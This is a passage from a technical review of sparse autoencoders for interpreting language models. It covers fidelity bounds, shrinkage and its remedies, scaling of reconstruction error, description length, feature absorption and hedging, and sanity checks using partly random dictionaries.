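The original model's true average loss is at most the proxy risk, plus the gap, plus the mismatch multiplied by the largest possible difference between two losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep that difference finite by mixing every prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The full bound adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks with more test text.

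For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the proxy risk was 6.21 bits, the gap 0.92 bits and the mismatch 0.0029. Multiplying the mismatch by the largest possible difference, about 17 bits, gives 0.05 bits, so the three terms add up to about 7.2 bits. Adding the sampling margin for 10,000 test sequences raises the bound to 7.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 17.0 bits, the risk of guessing uniformly among all tokens.

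A non-vacuous bound shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rebuilt activations preserve enough of the model's predictive ability to establish that the model beats uniform guessing. The model's advantage over guessing was not in doubt, and testing the model directly gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits. The bound from the rebuilt activations is still useful as a test of the SAE, because a poor SAE loosens it.

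The test is lenient because uniform guessing, like zero ablation, is an easy baseline to beat. The SAE at layer 20 passes even a stricter version if researchers supply 450,000 sequences. Yet patching at that layer raises the loss from 5.3 to 8.7 bits, and the patched model agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 36 percent of the time.

At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the bound would be vacuous however much test text was used, because the three measured terms alone add up to more than 17 bits. Between layer 4 and layer 30, the gap fell from 10.4 bits to 0.9, and agreement on the most likely token rose from under 1 percent to 67 percent. This is partly because an error at a late layer has fewer layers left in which to grow. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also compared the original and patched computations immediately after the patch and again several layers later, and found that errors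 at late layers started smaller and grew less over the same number of steps. Patching also reduced task performance less at late layers. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 36 percentage points at layer 4 and 5 points at layer 30.

The pattern did not hold in GPT-2 Small, where the main version of the bound hardly varied by layer. Some of the damage in Llama may also come from the test itself, which allowed 64 latents at a time, while the SAE at layer 30 was built to use 192. Certification took many more sequences as the limit tightened. The stricter version of the bound became non-vacuous after about 1,000 sequences with 128 latents, 5,000 with 64, 61,000 with 32, and 774,000 with 16. So for this SAE, a sparser code was less faithful, at least in the behavioral sense.

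The certificate does not cover the meaning of single latents because all three of its terms come from losses and from counts of which latents were active. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also shuffled the dictionary, so that each latent's strength was applied to another latent's direction, and the loss gap grew substantially. This shows that the reconstruction depends on the learned directions, but, as they point out, shuffling could do the same damage to a dictionary that nobody could interpret. They limit their claim to predictive behavior and exclude the meaning and causal role of individual latents.

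### Testing the mechanism

Sparsity can produce a wrong mechanism even when the outputs are right. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives an example with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates a layer. The layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list. It handles each number separately, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. Olah then made about 5 percent of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere.

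A faithful transcoder would need three latents for this input. Because training penalized active latents, the transcoder instead learned a single latent that recognized the whole input and produced the whole answer. That latent would be easy to label, but nothing in the layer corresponds to it. When the first number is lowered slightly, the layer lowers only its first output, whereas the memorizing latent weakens and contributes less to all three.

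Olah considers this a greater danger for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and Olah regards its latents as a valid description if they are clear and reconstruct the activation well. A transcoder describes a layer's computation, but it can match the layer's outputs on ordinary data using a different computation, which may give different results on unusual data.

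The standard test of a mechanism is to intervene on it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory, which centers on the interchange intervention. Researchers run a model on two inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other. In the calculator, 27 + 15 produces a carry of 1, and 21 + 13 produces a carry of 0. If an engineer copies the carry from the first sum into the second, an explanation that includes the carry predicts that the calculator will answer 44 instead of 34. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores an explanation by the share of such swaps whose outcome it predicts correctly.

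Bushnaq and colleagues add a stricter requirement. Suppose two parts of a model push its output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters, although removing either one alone would change the output. They therefore require that the output stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is removed, wholly or partly. Their decomposition meets this requirement only partly. When they searched for a damaging combination using 20 steps of optimization, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and with 160 steps it was 25. They do not think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, so it is unclear how much this result should count against the method.

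Even a perfect result may not single out one mechanism. *how far can observation take us* describes a tiny network trained on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several subsets of its neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and testing them on noisy or out-of-range inputs did not identify one as correct. Interventions narrow the choice, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that they can still leave more than one explanation. In small networks, several algorithms predicted the result of every interchange intervention, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the same network equally well.

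## What sparsity costs in reconstruction, and what is left out

The training loss of an ordinary SAE adds a penalty on activity to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

As before, x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The f's are the latents' strengths, which are never negative. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Every latent's direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the directions' lengths, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

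Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but this count changes only in whole steps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Limiting the sum of the latents' strengths instead provides a slope, but it also makes active latents weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage.

Suppose an activation is a single number x, and one latent with strength a reconstructs it. The loss is (x − a)² + λ|a|, where |a| = a because strengths are never negative. The loss is lowest where its slope, −2(x − a) + λ, is zero, which gives a = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, an activation of 2 is reconstructed as 1.8. An exact reconstruction would have a loss of 0.8, all of it from the penalty, while 1.8 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. For an activation of 0.15, the formula gives −0.05, but the strength can't be negative, so it becomes 0.

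The penalty is meant to switch off weak latents, but it also understates the strong ones, which does not make the code any sparser. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, for a dictionary of perpendicular directions, each surviving strength is too low by λ/2. With λ = 0.4 and 50 active latents, this shrinkage would add 50 × 0.2² = 2 to the squared error.

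### Designs that remove shrinkage

An encoder decides which latents are active and estimates how strong they are, but only the decision needs a penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore separate the two jobs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In a Gated SAE, one calculation scores each latent and lets it through if the score is positive, and another sets the latent's strength. The penalty applies only to the scores.

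On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs showed no systematic shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable fidelity. Scaling up the strengths of an ordinary SAE after training did not work as well, because the penalty had also affected the directions the SAE learned.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which use a threshold instead. Suppose an encoder gives a latent the value 2 when its property is present and 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU can remove the false reading only if the encoder subtracts at least 0.3 from every value, which reduces the 2 to 1.7 or less. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged.

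The penalty for a JumpReLU SAE is λ times the number of active latents. This count has no useful slope on a single activation, but its average over many activations does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that slope from values close to the threshold. In the one-number example, the best strength is now x if x² is greater than λ, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.4, the cutoff is about 0.63, so a true value of 2 stays at 2 and 0.15 still becomes 0. A true value of 0.5 also becomes 0, whereas the original penalty would have reduced it only to 0.3.

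A TopK SAE has no penalty, since it keeps the k largest strengths and discards the rest. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues fixed the choice of active latents and then adjusted their strengths to minimize the error. The strengths tended to go up in ordinary SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so ordinary SAEs must have had faults besides shrinkage.

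Removing shrinkage improves fidelity and does not seem to make latents harder to describe. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-workers had 12 raters judge 342 latents from Gated and ordinary SAEs, mostly without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The study was small, and the raters were the researchers themselves and their colleagues.

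### Why a limit on active latents still costs fidelity

Even when the active latents have perfect strengths, a sparse code loses any part of the signal that would take more latents to express. If a signal is spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular directions and the dictionary has one latent for each, 64 active latents capture 6.4 percent of it. For a signal spread at random over m directions, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves that a TopK SAE with k active latents captures a share at most on the order of k log m / m, which approaches zero as m grows and k stays fixed.

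A TopK SAE needs only one latent to represent a signal concentrated in one direction, so it captures the signal in full if it is strong enough to be selected. Limiting the number of active latents therefore preserves concentrated signals better than spread-out ones, regardless of their importance to the model. The proof assumes perpendicular directions, but a larger dictionary could include latents for common combinations of directions, which would capture more of a spread-out signal if it had any regularity.

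Limiting SAEs to fewer active latents increases their reconstruction error. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the residual error of SAEs with 8,192 latents on text from COCO, a collection of captioned images. For Gemma 3 1B, the residual was 0.277 with 32 active latents, 0.234 with 64 and 0.201 with 128. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 0.280, 0.242 and 0.215. Quadrupling the number of active latents removed only about a quarter of the residual in each model.

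Sparsity can affect the model's predictions more than it affects the reconstruction. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3 1.7B with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 had little effect on the variance explained but generally reduced how much the SAEs increased the model's loss. The latents that an L0 of 80 excludes may therefore carry little variance and still affect the output.

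The larger dictionary was not always better in this study. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into inconsistent fragments. The larger SAEs may also have been undertrained. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens an SAE needs grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6, so a dictionary four times larger should need about 2.3 times as many tokens. But He and colleagues list the same 5 billion tokens for both sizes.

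### Which trade-offs are forced

Researchers compare SAE designs by training each one at several sparsity levels and plotting error against L0. An SAE is on the frontier if no other SAE on the plot has both a lower error and a lower L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe low error and low L0 as being in tension, but only for a given training method and a fixed dictionary size. Changing either may lower both error and L0. A trade-off is forced only if no method could improve one without worsening the other.

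Part of the trade-off is unavoidable once the dictionary is fixed. The best code with at most 64 active latents can't have a higher error than the best code with at most 32, because any code that meets the limit of 32 also meets the limit of 64. We can't infer from this how much error a different dictionary would have.

Several new SAE designs have reduced the reconstruction error at a given sparsity. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs had lower error than Gated SAEs at every sparsity level tested, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. Randomly chosen latents from the three designs were about equally interpretable. The JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contained more latents than the Gated ones that were active on over 10 percent of tokens, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary with 131,000 latents, or at most about 80.

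TopK SAEs are also inefficient because they use the same number of active latents for every token, though a comma may need fewer than a technical term. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE whose number of active latents depends on the complexity of the input. With 16,384 latents, it had lower errors than the other SAEs tested at the same average sparsity. Some of the others needed more than ten times as many active latents to match it.

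Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different source of waste. In many language models, a few numbers in the activation are extremely large on certain tokens. These massive activations can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. On the affected tokens in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along that direction, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation.

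The same direction also inflates the variance explained. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Most released dictionaries are less affected, because their developers normalized the activations first or left out the extreme ones.

The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan found that this reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 34 percent in Qwen and by 1 to 5 percent in the other models, and reduced the damage to the models' predictions by up to 44 percent. In five of eight models, it improved the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity and also made the most important latents easier to describe, with labels that were clearly better at predicting their activity. In two models, the labels became worse.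 The standard SAEs had failed to reconstruct 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction, however, and in the models other than Qwen, most of that loss remained.

### How error falls as dictionaries grow

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of increasing size on activations from GPT-4 and fitted a curve to the results:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the share of variance left unexplained, and C is the compute used to train the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. The curve gives an error of 31 percent at one ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and 24 percent at one hundred-thousandth. If the curve held that far, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 15 percent.

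The constant 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect such a term, but including it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that activations may contain some structure that sparse directions describe badly, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. When they trained SAEs on pure noise, the error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 Small. Ten times as many latents would therefore reduce the error by about 9 percent on noise and 45 percent on real activations.

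A second fit includes both dictionary size and the number of active latents. Substituting values into it gives the following shares of unexplained variance.

| Active latents | 32,768 in dictionary | 131,072 in dictionary | No limit on dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 47% | 42% | 20% |
| 128 | 39% | 34% | 18% |
| 512 | 33% | 27% | 16% |

A larger dictionary improves fidelity at the same sparsity, but error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. Quadrupling the dictionary while keeping 32 active latents leaves a higher error than keeping the smaller dictionary and allowing 128 active latents. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need a larger dictionary to reach the same error at the same sparsity.

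The last column is an extrapolation, not a measured limit. The two fits disagree on the error floor, which is 9 percent in one and 16 to 20 percent in the other. In principle there is no floor, since an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent. The constants are therefore better read as a sign that error falls very slowly at the sizes researchers can train.

Curved features are one possible reason. Suppose a model represents the hour of the day as a point on a circle, and an SAE with eight evenly spaced directions can use only one at a time. The nearest direction usually misses the point slightly, so the SAE loses 5 percent of the squared length on average. With 16 directions it loses 1.3 percent. With two latents active at once, eight directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. A larger dictionary therefore compensates for a tighter limit on active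 latents here, but each latent then covers a narrower range of hours.

On a circle, halving the gaps between directions takes twice as many latents. On a surface with 15 dimensions, it would take about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times as many. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues looked for such effects in 844 published SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (*The Geometric Wall*, 2026). Error fell faster with dictionary size at some layers than at others, and the shape of the activations predicted this rate better than layer depth did. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate an error floor. Within each model, the estimated floors were higher at layers where the activations were more curved and varied in more dimensions.

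Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces in which the two varied independently. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell, and curvature for 9 percent. Curvature accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, and dimension for 23 percent.

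Zaher and colleagues argue that, when few latents may be active, curvature can leave an error that no dictionary removes. The strongest version of this claim fails for a circle, which a dictionary with enough directions can approximate as closely as desired using only one active latent. They acknowledge that nobody has tested dictionaries of unlimited size on real models, and that the largest published SAEs had less training relative to their size. Their evidence still suggests that some of the missing variance has a structure that a sparse set of straight directions describes inefficiently.

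### Counting the cost of the code

If a larger dictionary can always buy back fidelity, L0 alone is a poor measure of how simple a description is. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting the bits needed to send an SAE's code to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the message must identify the latent and give its strength. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, the cost per token is at most about:

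description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

One SAE on GPT-2 has 25,000 features (D), of which an average of 65 are active at once (L0). With 7 bits for each feature's value (B), identifying the active features and giving their values takes about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the original activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93 percent of the variance.

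A dictionary at the other extreme has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a figure of 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by the seven bits that record the latent's strength instead of adding them. Their conclusion still holds, because even with the corrected figure the sparsest possible code has a longer description than the ordinary SAE.

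By this formula, the fit by Gao and colleagues implies that enlarging the dictionary reduces error more per added bit than increasing the number of active latents. With 32 active latents out of 32,768, and again 7 bits per strength, the description takes 704 bits. Quadrupling the dictionary adds 64 bits and lowers the error from 47 to 42 percent. Quadrupling the number of active latents instead adds 2,112 bits and lowers the error to 39 percent. But the formula leaves out the dictionary itself, which has to be specified once. This omission matters much more to an analyst than to a computer, because the larger dictionary has 98,304 more latents that need labels.

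Description length also helps decide when a dictionary should have a separate latent for a combination of properties. Suppose two properties each occur on 10 percent of tokens, independently of each other. Two latents can represent them with an average L0 of 0.20. Replacing these with three latents, one for each property alone and one for both, lowers L0 to 0.19, so a penalty on L0 would favor the split. But if the code accounts for how often each latent is active, the split lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If the two properties instead occurred together on 9 percent of tokens, the split would shorten the description to about 0.60 bits.

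Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error but different sparsity. The latents resembled whole digits from the training data in the sparsest SAEs and small fragments in the least sparse. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes, which several digits could share. So for this dataset, the sparsest SAEs did not give the most useful parts, even though they reconstructed the images as well as the others did.

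A description can be short but unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can understand each latent separately and add up the meanings.

### Whether the model uses what is lost

The missing variance matters only if later layers use it, which neither the error nor L0 measures. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different information. For example, given the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), one SAE could reconstruct the first exactly and halve the second, while another does the reverse. Both would have the same error and L0, but a later layer that uses only the first number would get the correct values only from the first SAE.

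Wes Gurnee tested how SAE errors affect GPT-2 Small's predictions, in an experiment that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) discuss in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Gurnee compared replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction to replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. If the SAE's errors were like random noise, both replacements should have changed the model's predictions by about the same amount.

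In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors accumulating over many tokens did not explain it either, since the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. The gap is an average, and many reconstructions were no worse than random points while others were far worse. When Gurnee repeated the test on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

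The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and a random error is spread over all of them. If later layers were sensitive to only 50 of those dimensions, about 93 percent of the squared error would fall in the others and do no harm. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up studies by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim replaced the random direction with the direction from one real activation to another. With this baseline, the SAE's errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

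This reply resolves the puzzle but doesn't show that the errors are harmless. The differences between real activations usually affect the model's computation, so an error in the direction of such a difference is damaging. If an SAE's errors do about as much harm, they probably fall largely on directions that later layers use, which counts against the idea that the dictionary drops mainly noise.

Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding different parts of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so no large part of the error they examined was irrelevant to the model's predictions.

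### What larger dictionaries fail to recover

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the missing part from the original activation to find out what it consists of. Suppose an SAE reproduces every number in an activation except the third, which it always leaves out. Its error is then that number, and a linear formula can predict it perfectly. If what the SAE lost varied irregularly from one activation to the next, no linear formula would predict the error well.

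Engels and colleagues fitted formulas to predict an SAE's error from the activation, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the formulas on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the best linear formula accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector. The squared size of the error was more predictable, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance accounted for. Shrinkage cannot explain the result, because the predicted error often pointed in quite a different direction from the activation. The researchers infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

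Being able to predict an error doesn't mean we can describe it. The formula takes the whole activation as its input and has no labeled parts. An analyst can use it to flag tokens where the reconstruction is likely to be poor, but not to identify what property the dictionary missed.

Larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error. But at the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew with L0 held fixed, and fell only when more latents were active. At some other layers, where fewer SAEs were available, it also fell slightly with dictionary size. Larger SAEs had their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

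Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary and number of active latents per token, but used a stronger search method than the encoder to choose the latents and their strengths. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent and left its unpredictable part almost unchanged. The difficulty seems to lie more in the dictionary, or in the limit on active latents, than in the encoder's simple arithmetic.

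They also trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of one Gemma SAE's error, which were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the unpredictable part. A language model's labels for the latents were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the predictable part. The unpredictable part, which larger dictionaries fail to recover, is thus somewhat harder to describe and to reconstruct. But the differences are small, and both new SAEs left more than half the variance unexplained.

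## Units that read well and are still wrong

An SAE can rebuild activations well, using latents with convincing labels, and still misrepresent the model by dividing the activations into different features than the model does. Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features to check a dictionary against, so much of the evidence comes from artificial data, for which researchers choose the features and add them together to make activations. A dictionary trained on this data is correct if its latents match the chosen features.

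### A latent with a hole in it

Suppose a model represents "animal" with a direction p and "dog" with a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. Every dog is an animal, so the activation for a dog is p + c, while the activation for any other animal is p. The correct dictionary has one latent for each direction. On a dog, both latents are active at strength 1, for a total of 2.

A different dictionary keeps the latent for p but points the other along p + c. Every latent's direction has a length of 1, so this second latent needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct a dog. The reconstruction is exact, so the "animal" latent can stay at zero.

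Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but training favors the wrong one because its sparsity penalty on a dog is 1.41λ, compared with 2λ for the correct one. Their penalties on other animals are equal. Counting active latents also favors the wrong dictionary, since it uses one latent on a dog and the correct dictionary uses two. The encoder can keep the "animal" latent off for a dog simply by measuring the activation along p − c, which gives 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog.

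Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect absorption and prove that it lowers the training loss when one feature is active only if another is. The resulting latent responds to cats, horses and sheep but not to dogs. The usual label tests would rarely detect this omission. In a detection test, the snippets that activate the latent all contain animals, as the label predicts, and the snippets that don't activate it are a random sample. If one in 1,000 of these inactive snippets mentions a dog, a sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. The label "animals" could therefore get a nearly perfect score even though the latent never responds to dogs.

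Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words that start with S but did not activate on "short". The model could spell the word, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labeled activations) could detect from the model's activation that it starts with S.

A second latent, active on variants of the word "short", carried the missing information. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but on this word it was about five times as strong as the main latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Turning it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than turning off any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe. The model was therefore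 using first-letter information from a latent that an analyst would have labeled "short".

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. The type of mistake depended on the sparsity. With few active latents, the first-letter latents tended to fail to activate on words that began with their letter, and with many, they tended to activate on words that began with other letters. These tests cover only spelling, where anyone can check the first letter of every word. For a property such as deception, nobody has a complete list of cases that could be used to find the ones a latent misses.

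### Latents that mix related features

In the dog example, the dictionary had enough latents for both features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes what happens when a dictionary has too few. Suppose 30 percent of tokens concern an animal other than a dog, 10 percent concern a dog, and the dictionary has one latent, whose encoder and decoder use the same direction. If the latent points exactly along p, it rebuilds other animals perfectly but leaves out c on dogs, so the average squared error is 0.10.

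Tilting the latent toward c lowers the error. The best direction is about p + 0.3c, with an average error of 0.07. This latent has a small error on every animal, but it recovers part of what the pure "animal" latent missed on dogs. A sparsity penalty does not prevent the tilt, because the mixed latent is active on the same tokens as the pure one. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other.

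The researchers call this hedging. It comes from the reward for accurate reconstruction, whereas absorption comes from the reward for sparsity. Changing the dictionary's size can't fix both, because hedging gets worse as dictionaries get smaller and absorption gets worse as they get larger.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new ones could now represent, their directions should have shifted along those of the new latents. They shifted more than chance would explain at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the larger SAEs. The researchers expect hedging to be the norm, because even very large SAEs seem to lack latents for some features, and most features probably have some correlation with others.

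### When the wrong dictionary has the lower error

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if it allows too few latents to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, some of which tended to occur together. The true L0, the average number of features active at once, was 11. An SAE with 50 latents learned every feature exactly when its L0 was 11, but every latent was a mixture of features when its L0 was 5.

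The wrong dictionary still reconstructed the activations better than the correct one under the same limit, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. With only five latents active, the correct dictionary must omit about six features on an average activation. A latent that also contains a little of each feature that usually occurs with its own can restore part of what is missing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, small changes to the correct dictionary can lower its error. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8, and training mixed the features. Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct.

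In the experiment, moving along the frontier of error against L0 changed what the latents meant. With an L0 of 5, the SAE's latents were blends of features rather than the five most important of the 11 active features. This undermines the way researchers usually read a frontier plot, treating L0 as a free choice and each point as the same kind of description in more or less detail.

The plot can also rank training methods in the wrong order. Below the true L0, a method that found the correct dictionary would have a higher error than an ordinary SAE, so a researcher comparing the two would reject the correct one. The lower error of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs at a given sparsity does not by itself show that their latents are closer to the model's features.

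In the artificial data, the latents' directions overlapped least at the true L0, which suggests a way to find the right L0 for a real model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied this test to Gemma 2 2B, it gave the same L0 at which small sets of latents were best at detecting known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The agreement is encouraging, but the artificial data had a true L0 only because the researchers built it from straight, perpendicular directions. A real model may have no single correct L0, particularly if some of its features are curved.

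Raising L0 can also make latents less consistent across paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, the rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when the number of latents allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

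Most of the latents that dropped out had barely passed the cutoff. In one SAE, latents closest to the cutoff disappeared 94 percent of the time, and those farthest from it less than 1 percent. Some rare latents may track exact wording, and those should switch off when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but it would not obviously explain why the figure gets worse as the limit rises.

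### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger artificial test with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 active at a time. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK is like TopK but applies its limit to a whole batch of activations instead of to each one. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the number of features and roughly how many were active at a time.

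In the more realistic version of the data, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common. An SAE can miss so many features and still explain so much variance partly because the common features account for most of the activity. Under the formula Korznikov and colleagues used to set the frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all activity.

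Rarity is only part of the explanation. When the researchers made all features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding three out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on each activation, but they regard this advantage as a product of the simplified data because they saw nothing similar on real activations.

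There is no list of correct features for real activations, so the researchers tested whether ordinary SAEs score better than SAEs that could learn very little. They limited what these comparison SAEs could learn by restricting their training in three ways.

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents keep random directions throughout training.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the cutoff and the decoder.
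- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent's direction can move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The table gives other results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The concept test measures how accurately a classifier can detect a known concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single latent. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes latents to change one fact but not others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

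| SAE | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction within 37 degrees of a random start has almost no chance of lining up with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues put the probability that any of the 73,728 latents could do so below 10⁻³¹⁵. Yet the soft-frozen SAE's labels were nearly as good as the ordinary SAE's, and its edits were just as good. High scores on these tests therefore do not show that a latent's direction is one of the model's features.

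But these SAEs were less random than they sound. With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn freely, and it determines when each latent is active. The interpretability score tests only when a latent is active, so the 0.87 may reflect real patterns that the encoder found. The decoder directions could also learn something, since one that has turned 37 degrees has a component of 0.6 in a new direction and 0.8 in its original one. The frozen encoder is a harder test for labels, and with it only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

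Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted SAEs in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on the concept and editing tests in about two-thirds. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### How small a difference the tests can detect

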